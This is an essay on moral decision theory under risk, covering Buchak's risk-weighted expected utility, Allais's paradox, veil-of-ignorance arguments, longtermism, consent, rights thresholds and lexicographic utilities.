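*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) explains the theory with the example of a man who can keep a dull but stable job (utility 4) or join a risky start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of failing (utility 1), a 0.5 chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 0.29 chance of great success (utility 6) and a 0.01 chance of amazing success (utility 7).

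We can calculate the start-up's expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. He is certain to get at least 1. He has a 0.8 chance of getting at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least another 2 on top of that, and a 0.01 chance of a final 1. The sum is

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

so someone who maximises expected utility narrowly prefers the start-up. Buchak's change is to replace each of these probabilities *p* with a weight *r*(*p*), where *r* is the person's *risk function*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the sum becomes

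1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10,

and he should keep his job. If *r*(*p*) is the square root of *p*, the start-up scores 4.88 and he should join it.

For a prospect with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, the formula is

REU = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)].

In general, let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub> be the outcomes from worst to best, and let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability of doing at least as well as *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. Then

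REU = *u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + Σ<sub>*i* ≥ 2</sub> *r*(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>) × [*u*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *u*(*x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)].

An impossible improvement gets no weight and a certain one gets full weight, so *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. Buchak also requires *r* to be continuous and to rise whenever *p* rises, so every possible improvement counts for something (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*). If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak calls a person *risk-avoidant* if her risk function is convex, like *p*², so that less likely improvements count for disproportionately little. Maximin is the limiting case, in which an improvement counts for nothing unless it is certain.

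With the function *p*², a gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is the average utility someone would get if she took the gamble twice and kept only the worse result.

The economist John Quiggin had proposed the same formula in 1982, but he interpreted the weights as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that depart from the known probabilities. Buchak's risk-avoidant person believes the probabilities but cares more about what happens in the worse cases.

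### Allais's choices

Someone might suspect that this is only a complicated way of describing diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each extra dollar to matter less to a person the more she has. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows the difference. In a common version, someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the options pay as follows:

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
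|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| A3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| A4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Ahmed writes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people prefer A1 to A2 but A4 to A3. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes these preferences consistent with expected utility. A1 and A2 pay the same if the number is above 11, and so do A3 and A4. If the number is 11 or lower, both choices are between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Diminishing marginal utility can explain why someone takes the certain million in both choices, but not why she takes it in only one.

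Buchak's theory can explain it. Let the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let *r*(*p*) = *p*². A1 then scores 1 and A2 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while A3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and A4 scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. Reducing the chance of getting at least $1 million from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the score by about 0.02, but reducing it from 11 to 10 per cent lowers the score by only about 0.002.

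Allais's choices are evidence that a curved utility function is not enough, and so is a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Armendt notes in *On Risk and Rationality* that the theorem strongly suggests such curves cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 no matter how rich she was. If only the curve of her utility function explained this, she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

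### Risk weighting and the gas leak

In Hansson's gas leak, the manager can give one repairman a 0.9 chance of dying or give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance. Let utility be minus the number of deaths, and let *r*(*p*) = *p*². The repairman has a 0.1 chance of surviving, so sending him in scores

−1 + 0.1² × 1 = −0.99.

If the wind will carry the gas either to everyone or to no one, releasing it scores

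−10,000 + 0.999² × 10,000 = −19.99.

If the neighbours' fates are independent, the score is about −11.8. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but the theory scores them differently, so it distinguishes a scattered danger from a possible catastrophe.

Sending the repairman in still scores higher, whichever risk-avoidant function is used. Such a function never scores a prospect above its expected utility, so releasing the gas scores −10 at best, while sending the repairman in can never score below −1. In the milder version, with a hundred people whose fates are independent, risk weighting makes the fair-minded option look worse, as we would expect from Keeney's theorem. The expected deaths differ by only 0.1, but the fair-minded option scores about −1.5 and the alternative scores −0.99.

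Hansson's cautious person prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, and the theory also supports this preference less than it first appears to. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the options score about −0.002 and −0.001, so the theory recommends the one that could kill fifty. This function roughly doubles the weight of any very unlikely disaster, so it ranks the two options in the same order as expected value does.

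A risk function can match the cautious person's ranking only if it increases the weight of rarer disasters by a larger factor. The function *r*(*p*) = 1 − √(1 − *p*) does this by giving a disaster of probability *q* a weight of √*q*. The scores are then about −0.03 and −0.16, and this ranking matches hers. But a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death now has the weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance, which would rule out much of ordinary life. Buchak herself regards a person who always stays at home for fear of a car accident as coherent but unreasonable.

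A risk function also cannot fit a regulator who counts every death equally, is indifferent between two certain deaths and an even chance of one or three, but refuses an even chance of none or four. Both gambles use the same weight, *r*(½), and her indifference about the smaller one fixes it at ½, which implies that she should be indifferent about the larger one too. To keep her preferences, she would have to reject the sure-thing principle in a different way from Buchak.

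### Behind the veil of ignorance

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) also uses her theory to argue about how to distribute benefits when nothing is uncertain. She uses Harsanyi and Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose a society without knowing their own position in it. Like Harsanyi, she assumes that the parties have an equal chance of occupying each position and agree on how good each would be, but her parties maximise risk-weighted expected utility.

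Since reasonable people have different attitudes to risk, Buchak needs to explain which attitude the parties should share. She finds the answer in how we choose for strangers. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm, leaving him in moderate pain, but would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. Buchak thinks you should give him ice, unless you know that he would take the risk or a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

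She generalises this into a *Risk Principle*. If we know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose for him as he would choose for himself. Otherwise, we should assume he has the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Her defence is that we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off, and telling a man in intense pain that it might have been a spasm is a poor justification.

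Parties who share this cautious attitude give more weight to the worse positions in society, but some weight to every position. Buchak calls the resulting view *relative prioritarianism*. Unlike ordinary prioritarians, she gives priority according to how a person ranks compared with others. With two people and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the worse off has a weight of ¾ and the better off ¼. Taking one unit of well-being from the worse off is an improvement only if the better off gains more than three units.

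In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) asks how this view applies when the distributions are uncertain. Buchak's article leaves this question aside, but it has to be answered in the mixture appraisal problem. Nebel considers two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. The following table gives four of the options he considers, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the matching rank weights.

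| Policy | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan | Value of the distribution in each state | Value of the prospect for Cat, Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| X | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 32 |
| Y | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| Z | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

An ex post planner evaluates the distribution in each state and then applies the risk weights. She scores W at 32 and X at 31.5, so she chooses W, although X offers both Cat and Dan a better prospect. An ex ante planner evaluates each person's prospect and then applies the weights for rank. She scores X at 31.5 and Y at 32, so she chooses Y, although X produces a better distribution in both states.

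Someone behind the veil does not know which state will occur or whether she is Cat or Dan, so she instead applies the risk weights to all four equally likely positions at once. She prefers Z to W, although W produces a better distribution in both states, and to Y, although Y offers both people a better prospect. Nebel finds this especially awkward for Buchak, because she wanted to justify the chosen distribution to each person. He claims only to cast doubt on the argument connecting relative prioritarianism to her theory of rational choice, not to refute either view.

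He also proves that the conflict does not depend on the veil or on weights for rank. Allais's prizes illustrate this. Suppose Eve and Gus both prefer A1 to A2 and A4 to A3. If the number is above 11, Eve will get $1 million and Gus will get nothing. If it is 11 or lower, one of them will get $1 million for certain and the other will get $5 million, or nothing if the number is 1. If the certain million goes to Eve, she faces A1 and Gus faces A4. If it goes to Gus, she faces A2 and he faces A3, so both prefer the first arrangement. Whatever the number is, the two arrangements lead to the same distribution, except that Eve and Gus may swap places. An impartial consequentialist who looks only at final distributions therefore has no reason to favour either arrangement, but the ex ante Pareto principle requires her to favour the first.

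Other critics object to the veil itself. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that Buchak's version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable and that her view fails as an answer to Rawls's question about justice. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that parties who dislike *ambiguity* (not knowing the probabilities) would choose a form of egalitarianism with a quite different structure.

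### Losses over a sequence of choices

Anyone with Allais's preferences violates the sure-thing principle, and this can leave her worse off. Suppose A2 also gives her a bonus worth 0.001 units of utility if the number is above 11. With the same utilities and risk function as before, A2 now scores about 0.991, so she still chooses A1.

Then someone offers to tell her whether the number is above 11. If it is, A2 pays slightly more than A1. If it is not, A2 gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which scores 1.65, compared with 1 for A1. She will therefore want to switch to A2 whatever she hears, and will pay a small fee to do so. She ends up with A2 minus the fee, when she could have chosen A2 for nothing. If she foresees this, she may instead pay not to hear the news, and end up with A1 minus a fee.

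Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* sets out Buchak's replies. She does not defend the person who takes whatever looks best at each moment and so pays to switch. A resolute person would avoid any loss by choosing A1 and keeping to it. A sophisticated person, who predicts her own later choices and plans around them, would pay to avoid the news. Buchak denies that this is irrational. The sophisticated person would do better to refuse to pay and then keep A1, but she cannot now decide what she will choose later.

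These replies work better for a private gambler than for a consequentialist in public office. A sophisticated regulator might spend public money to delay a safety study until after her decision, even though she knows that either finding would change her choice. A resolute regulator would ignore the study and follow her earlier plan, which exposes her to Gustafsson's objection that resolute agents depart from consequentialism.

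### A gamble among other gambles

Critics have also constructed sets of simultaneous bets on which a follower of the theory seems sure to lose. For example, a risk-inclined person might accept a bet on an event at worse than even odds, and a bet against it at equally bad odds. Buchak answers that such a person would not accept both, because the value of a bet depends on the other risks the person already holds. This solves the problem, but it means that nobody can correctly assess a gamble without considering everything else that is uncertain.

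The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have pressed this difficulty. Caution that seems appropriate when we consider a gamble alone may disappear when we consider it together with all the other gambles in a person's life.

Consider a donor with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who can cure one person of blindness for certain or take an even chance of curing three people or none. Evaluated alone, the gamble scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the certain cure scores 1, so she chooses the certain cure. But suppose she cares about the total number of people cured, and chance events elsewhere make this total normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten. If those events are independent of her gamble, the gamble adds about 1.44 to her score and the certain cure adds 1, so she should gamble.

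This happens because most of the difference between good and bad totals already comes from the background uncertainty. Her own gamble makes the bad totals only a little worse, so the theory values it at close to its average of 1.5.

The problem is particularly serious for consequentialists, because the outcomes they evaluate include much more than the results of one decision. Suppose that the number of deaths in the world this year from all other causes has a standard deviation of 100,000. Once these deaths are counted, releasing the factory's gas when it will reach either everyone or no one lowers the manager's score by about 10.3 instead of 19.99, which removes almost all the extra weight that the theory gave to the catastrophe.

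She could restore her risk aversion by considering only the deaths that her decision might cause, but would then have to explain why a consequentialist should ignore the rest of the world. Risk aversion is easier to preserve when the stakes are large compared with everything else that is uncertain.

### Whose attitude to risk?

If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, someone who chooses for other people must decide which to use. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2023) considers whether the chooser may use any reasonable attitude, must use a particular one, or must defer to the people affected. Buchak's Risk Principle combines deference with a cautious default. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that a single framework should govern both risky choices for another person and the distribution of benefits and burdens between people.

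Deference is most attractive in medicine, where doctors already consider how much patients value different results. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* reports Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should also consider patients' attitudes to risk. Two patients might agree about how bad a disability would be and how likely an operation is to cause it, yet reasonably make different decisions.

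*Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht 2021) describes two dominant views about choosing for somebody else. One requires the decision-maker to maximise that person's expected utility, and the other requires her to be risk-averse. Hecht argues that she may sometimes choose a riskier option even if its expected utility is lower. The difficulty is finding a justification that the person can accept however the gamble turns out. Hecht thinks this is easier if all the options are bad, as they might be for a patient whose safe treatment would only prolong severe pain.

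Deference gives much less guidance when one decision affects many people. The factory's 10,000 neighbours will differ in their attitudes to risk, and the manager cannot adopt all of them. Pettigrew suggests that she might use an aggregate of the attitudes of everyone affected, perhaps with extra weight for the most risk-averse. He also considers the view that each agent should apply her own attitude to moral choices. On that view, two equally impartial managers with the same evidence might have different duties.

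### Risk aversion and human extinction

Pettigrew's main argument concerns *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent global priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually defend these priorities by appealing to expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of which futures are good and asks what follows if we replace expected utility with a risk-averse rule.

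He considers four possible futures. A unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any one time.

| Future | Value | Current probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 |
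| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and increases it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Supporting the Happy Future Fund has much higher expected utility, adding about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

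With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the order reverses. The long happy future is the best outcome, so its weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The long miserable future is the worst, so its weight roughly doubles, to 2 in 10 million. The miserable future now has about 2,000 times the weight of the happy one. The Happy Future Fund lowers the score by about 18 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount.

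Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' view of value or with their consequentialism, and he does not say which conclusion we should draw. A defender of either can answer that the risk-averse rule is at fault, since a rule that implies we should end humanity because of a 1 in 10 million danger may not be reasonable for moral choices. But the rule uses the same risk function that leads us to reject the start-up, and Buchak's default for choices on behalf of strangers is the most cautious reasonable attitude, which could be even more cautious than this function.

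A better reply is that the result depends on a fragile feature of the model. The Happy Future Fund does harm because preventing extinction makes a miserable future more likely in exact proportion. But the fund also aims to improve future lives. If this work reduced the probability of the miserable future by even one part in 100,000, it would cancel the increase, and the fund would again do better than the Quiet End Foundation. A risk-averse donor therefore has a strong reason to work against the worst futures, which need not lead her to support extinction. The reply does not help someone choosing between two charities that work exactly as Pettigrew describes.

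### Consent and intention

None of these calculations depends on whether the people whose world might end have agreed to the risk. Similarly, sending in the repairman scores −0.99 whether or not he volunteers, and two equally dangerous brick-throwers have the same score under every risk function, whatever they intend. Buchak's theory rejects the sure-thing principle but keeps stochasticism, so an action's value still depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities.

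Deferring to a person's attitude to risk comes closer to respecting consent. Buchak leaves open whether we may take a risk for someone because we know he would want to take it or because he has agreed to it. These reasons can conflict. A surgeon may know that her patient usually accepts much worse odds than the operation offers, but if he has refused the operation, his general taste for risk does not permit her to perform it.

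## Writing consent, rights and agency into the outcomes

The most direct reply to Hansson's complaint about consent and intention is to keep expected utility but include these factors in the description of each outcome. If consent matters, then "dies from a risk she accepted" and "dies from a risk she refused" are different outcomes, and a consequentialist can give them different utilities.

Suppose that a factory's fumes give one neighbour a 1 in 100 chance of death. Let death have a utility of −100, and let exposure to the risk without consent have a utility of −5 whether or not she dies. If she agreed to the risk, the factory scores

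0.01 × −100 = −1.

If she did not, it scores

0.99 × −5 + 0.01 × −105 = −6.

If what the factory produces is worth 3, the owner may run it with her consent but not without it. A consequentialist can treat intention similarly, by subtracting something from every outcome in which one person tried to kill another. Throwing a brick at somebody to kill them then scores worse than throwing one carelessly, even if both are equally likely to kill.

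But a fixed penalty of 5 cannot be right for every risk. Someone who drives through a town may expose each of 10,000 people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death without asking any of them. The possible deaths lower the journey's score by only 0.001, but the missing consent lowers it by 50,000, and no ordinary journey is worth that much. The penalty therefore has to shrink with the risk. If it is 5 for each percentage point of risk, the factory still scores −6 without consent, but the journey scores only −0.006.

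This proportional penalty gives the same scores as a simpler theory, on which a death without consent has a utility of −600 and someone who survives a risk they didn't consent to has lost nothing. Both theories lead to the same decisions, but only the proportional penalty implies that the survivor has suffered something bad. A consequentialist who adopts the simpler theory never has to mention exposure to risk.

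With consent included in the gas leak case, sending in a volunteer scores −90 on these figures, while ordering in an unwilling repairman scores −540. But the neighbours have not consented either, and releasing the gas scores −6,000, so the theory still implies that the manager should order the repairman in rather than release the gas.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

To *consequentialize* a theory about rights, consent or agency is to restate it as a ranking of suitably described outcomes. For example, some people think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates this view by ranking every outcome in which the agent has killed an innocent person below every outcome in which she has let innocent people die. An agent who always brings about the highest-ranked outcome she can will then never kill an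 innocent person.

The restated theory gives the same verdicts as the original, but not necessarily for the same reasons. Someone who believes in rights may think that the factory wrongs the neighbour because she never agreed to the danger. The figure of −5 measures how much this matters but does not explain why. According to the encyclopedia, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele applied the same idea to risk in 2010. A theory may rank risky options in the same order as expected utility does, even if nobody who holds the theory would justify the ranking by appealing to utility. Representation theorems make this less surprising, since they derive the utilities from facts about which options are permissible.

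Some theories are hard to treat this way. When an agent has a finite number of options, at least one has the highest expected utility, so the formula always permits something. It therefore cannot represent a moral dilemma in which every option is wrong. It also allows little *supererogation*, which means doing more good than duty requires. If giving a kidney to a stranger has the highest expected utility, the formula makes it a duty.

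### Can a risk be part of an outcome?

Hansson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the moral significance of taking a risk is not part of any possible outcome, however fully we describe it.

Hansson's objection does not apply to every case involving consent or intention. A surgeon can be certain to operate on a patient against her will, and a person can be certain to hit the target she aims at. We can describe both events without mentioning a probability, so a consequentialist can include them in her outcomes. For his objection, Hansson needs a case in which the wrong consists in the risk itself.

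"Survived an unconsented 1 per cent risk of death" is such a case. We can list it in a table as an outcome and give it a utility, but it describes more than what happened to the neighbour, because it also implies that her death had a probability of 0.01. If that probability had been 0.2, she would have survived a greater danger, and her survival would presumably have a lower utility. In standard expected utility theory, however, the utility of an outcome does not depend on how probable it was or on what else might have happened.

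Writing risks into the outcomes also requires prospects that cannot exist. Martin Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that a standard representation theorem covers all the lotteries we can construct from a set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. If "survived an unconsented 1 per cent risk" is an outcome, one of these lotteries must give it a probability of 1. But if the neighbour is certain to survive, she faces no risk of death. Another lottery must give her an even chance of surviving the risk or never being exposed to it, which is also impossible because anyone who might survive a 1 per cent risk might also die from it.

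The impossible lotteries matter because the theorem uses them to measure utilities. If surviving the unconsented risk has a utility of −5, then surviving it for certain should be exactly as bad as accepting a 5 per cent chance of death. We cannot test this figure by asking which of the two we should choose, because nobody could offer us a risk of death that we were certain to survive. A consequentialist can still pick a number, but this proof no longer supports her claim that it is correct.

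The consequentialist can reply that we do judge such outcomes after the event. Suppose the neighbour learns, years later, that the factory once exposed her to a 1 per cent risk of death. She knows she survived, but she can still ask how bad it was that she had been in danger. The consequentialist needs a version of decision theory that can use the neighbour's answer.

### Giving chances a value of their own

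Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, offer such a theory. They imagine a driver who arrives home and finds that one of her wheels was so loose that only luck kept it on. According to the usual view in decision theory and risk analysis, the danger no longer matters, because there was no accident. Under this view, which they call *Chance Neutrality*, we should not care how likely something was once we know whether it happened.

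One of Stefánsson and Bradley's counterexamples concerns Ann, a mountaineer who wants to avoid death and injury but thinks a climb is worth little without some risk of them. They argue that a defender of Chance Neutrality cannot explain this by the excitement of the climb or the pride she feels afterwards, because she would value an equally exciting simulated climb much less, and she is proud because she thinks facing a real danger is worthwhile. Their other example is close to Diamond's coin toss. Bob does not want his father's spare watch, but he is outraged when his father decides to give it to Bob's sibling, and satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead.

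In their theory, an outcome has two parts, a full description of what happens and a full description of the chances. The value of imposing the risk on the neighbour is

*V*(risk) = 0.99 × *V*(survives after the risk) + 0.01 × *V*(dies after the risk).

The weights 0.99 and 0.01 come from David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which requires anyone who knows the objective chance of an event to have the same degree of belief that it will happen. If Chance Neutrality is true, we can delete "after the risk" from both terms. The value of the risk is then the average of the values of living and dying, weighted by their probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley call this last claim *Linearity* and prove that Chance Neutrality and the Principal Principle together imply it. They think rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, so they conclude that it does not require Chance Neutrality.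 If we drop Chance Neutrality and enter −5 and −105 for the two outcomes, the formula gives −6, as before.

Stefánsson and Bradley avoid the problem of impossible lotteries by building on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns values to propositions, such as "the neighbour survives after a 1 per cent risk", and does not require that anyone could combine them in whatever proportions she liked. The theory also places a clear limit on how we may redescribe outcomes. Broome would count losing the watch with fair treatment and losing it without fair treatment as different outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this preserves Chance Neutrality in name only, since the treatment is fair because Bob had a chance. They prefer to include chances explicitly and give up the principle.

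Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) use a similar idea in *What Is Risk Aversion?* to question risk functions like Buchak's. They complain that a separate risk function makes people's attitudes to risk look wholly distinct from their desires. If Ann wants to face danger for its own sake, that is one of her desires, and it belongs with her utilities.

A consequentialist who wants to use this theory against Hansson must add to it in two ways. First, Stefánsson and Bradley argue only that a person may rationally care about chances for their own sake. They expressly do not claim that chances have objective value, so the consequentialist must argue for that separately. Second, the chances in their theory are objective, and a reckless person may be wrong about them. The engineer who left the bridge unreinforced had evidence that made collapse as likely as not, but the steel may have been strong enough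 all along, in which case the objective chance of collapse was arguably zero. To capture what was wrong with her decision, the outcome would have to include what her evidence supported as well as the chances.

Even with these additions, the theory supports part of Hansson's view. To work out the value of a risk, someone must first decide how bad it is to be in danger, which is a moral judgment about risk. The values of living and dying and their probabilities are no longer enough.

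### Thresholds and the two skiers

A defender of rights who would rather not weigh them against other goods can forbid any act whose probability of violating a right is above some threshold. Nozick doubted that anyone could justify a particular threshold, and Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 that thresholds also lead to contradictory advice.

In their example, two skiers are going down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him first. You accept a moral theory that tells you to kill someone who is deliberately threatening others, but absolutely forbids you to kill someone who threatens them innocently. You do not know whether either skier realises what he is doing. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier and you may shoot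 the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.92² = 0.154,

so you may not shoot both.

Judging each shot separately doesn't help if you have only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. That single act would have a 15.4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the theory would forbid it, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each person whose rights are at stake. Each skier has only an 8 per cent chance of being wronged, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections. The original difficulty returns if several acts each threaten the same person. Huemer also points out that the rule favours spreading a risk widely even when this does far more harm. With a threshold of 10 per cent,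 it permits exposing a hundred people to a 9 per cent chance of death, which will kill nine on average, but forbids exposing one person to an 11 per cent chance.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the trouble extends beyond simple thresholds. It affects any theory that permits some risks of violating a constraint, absolutely forbids others, and judges each act by its prospect alone, without comparing it with the alternatives. Such a theory will sometimes forbid a group of acts while permitting each of them. It will also fail to help an agent whose options are all above the limit. If she must take either a 20 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, the theory forbids both and gives her no reason to choose the smaller risk.

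### Absolute priority and limited benefits

A theory that compares options can avoid these failures, so defenders of rights must return to utilities. They need utilities on which small benefits never add up to a justification for killing. Smith discusses the view that we should let any number of people suffer a mild headache rather than kill one innocent person. If each headache is equally bad, the obvious way to represent this view is to make the death infinitely bad.

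An infinite disutility is still infinite when multiplied by a tiny probability. Smith imagines a doctor with three drugs that will each cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 1 in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest, but all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the formula permits her to choose any of them.

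*Lexicographic* utilities solve this problem. We give each outcome two numbers and compare the second numbers only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only if they begin with the same letter. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), killing someone is worse than any number of headaches. The three drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor must choose the safest.

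The drawback is that the slightest risk to life outweighs everything else. If driving to a pharmacy has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing somebody, you may not drive there to fetch painkillers for a friend, or even for a million friends. Lee-Stronach and Smith respond by allowing agents to ignore sufficiently small risks. This permits the drive, but Smith warns that it can leave the theory with no outcomes to evaluate. Suppose you take a painkiller at random from a pile of 100 million, one of which is poisoned, and you may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 50 million. You may then ignore the outcome in which you take the poisoned pill. But if you count taking each pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so you may ignore them all. Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes based on how abnormal they would be, not how improbable they are.

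Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020) proposed a different solution, which uses ordinary numbers but caps the value of benefits. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but an act with almost a 10 per cent risk of doing so is permissible if enough lives are at stake. This is much closer to what most people believe than a ban on the slightest risk, and a theorist can represent a stricter constraint by choosing a larger disutility.

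Limiting value creates its own problems. Each additional person must count for less than the one before, although her life matters just as much to her. In the case of the two skiers, suppose that saving *n* people has a value of 100 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>), which approaches 100 as *n* increases, and that each skier has a 5 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting one skier saves ten people, which is worth 65, and has an expected harm of 50. Shooting both saves twenty people, which is worth only 88, and has an expected harm of 100. You should therefore shoot exactly one. The number of bullets no longer matters, but the ten people you leave to die had as strong a claim to be rescued as the ten you saved.

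The theory also makes an agent extremely cautious when she can do a great deal of good for certain. If saving a thousand people is worth 99, she will save a thousand for certain rather than take a 98 per cent chance of saving everyone in the world. If she would choose the thousand by a fair lottery, the risky option gives everybody a far better chance of survival, so her choice violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

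Lee-Stronach answers that the limit has a moral basis and is not just a mathematical trick, because the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. If you make a society happy by torturing a child, the happiness may count for little in favour of what you did. He traces this idea to Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of the value of everything else. This is a serious defence of limited benefits, but less obviously one of consequentialism, because it makes the value of a good result depend on whether the agent was entitled to bring it about.

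### Risk as a separate dimension

Another way to avoid describing risks as outcomes is to evaluate them separately and then combine the results. Martin Peterson did this in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013). He held that an act can be partly right and partly wrong, and that its overall rightness depends on several dimensions, including well-being, equality and risk. An act is right in the risk dimension to the degree that it is likely to have the best consequences.

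Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, test this proposal on Jill's three drugs. Drug A is certain not to be the best, so its degree of rightness with respect to risk is 0. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being the best, so theirs is 0.5. Peterson's measure therefore rates the two drugs that might kill the patient above drug A in the dimension that should count against them. Peterson also recommended that agents choose at random, giving each option a probability that reflects its moral force. Andrić and Tanyi calculate that Jill would then have no chance of prescribing drug A.

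Peterson could instead measure rightness with respect to risk by expected value, which would favour drug A. But he judges well-being and equality by what actually happens, which Jill cannot know in advance. Andrić and Tanyi argue that if he used expected values for those dimensions too, a separate dimension for risk would seem unnecessary. His measure also leaves out consent and intention, so it rates the two brick-throwers the same if their throws are equally likely to have the best consequences.

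The *mean–risk principle* is a more promising version of the same strategy. According to *Evaluation of an Act*, the utility of an act is its expected utility ignoring the risk, plus the utility of the risk considered in itself. For the factory, this is −1 for the possible death and −5 for the unconsented exposure, again totalling −6. The penalty belongs to the act, so nobody has to imagine a prospect in which the neighbour is certain to survive a danger, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

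### Has consequentialism answered the problem?

That decision prompts the most common complaint about consequentializing, that it is trivial. We chose −5 because we already thought an unconsented 1 per cent risk was about as bad as an accepted 6 per cent risk. If somebody disagrees, we can change the number or make the penalty rise sharply above some level of danger. If we may always redescribe outcomes to avoid a counterexample, the principles of decision theory no longer exclude anything. Stefánsson and Bradley note that Broome himself recognised this problem.

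The complaint is partly unfair, because a number that fits one case can have implications for others. Anyone who accepts the proportional penalty must accept that one death without consent is as bad as six deaths from accepted risks. Someone who finds that ratio too high or too low may revise their view of the original case. Revising judgments this way is useful, but it is closer to Hansson's consolidation than to deriving judgments about risks from judgments about certainties.

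A better test is whether it matters who commits the violation. Suppose a manager can stop two other factories from each imposing an unconsented 1 per cent risk on someone, but only by imposing the same risk on a third person who has refused it. If unconsented exposure simply makes an outcome worse, she should impose the risk, since one exposure scores −6 and two score −12. Many defenders of rights would say she must not, because they believe in *agent-centred constraints*, which give each of us a stronger reason not to violate rights ourselves than to prevent other people from violating them.

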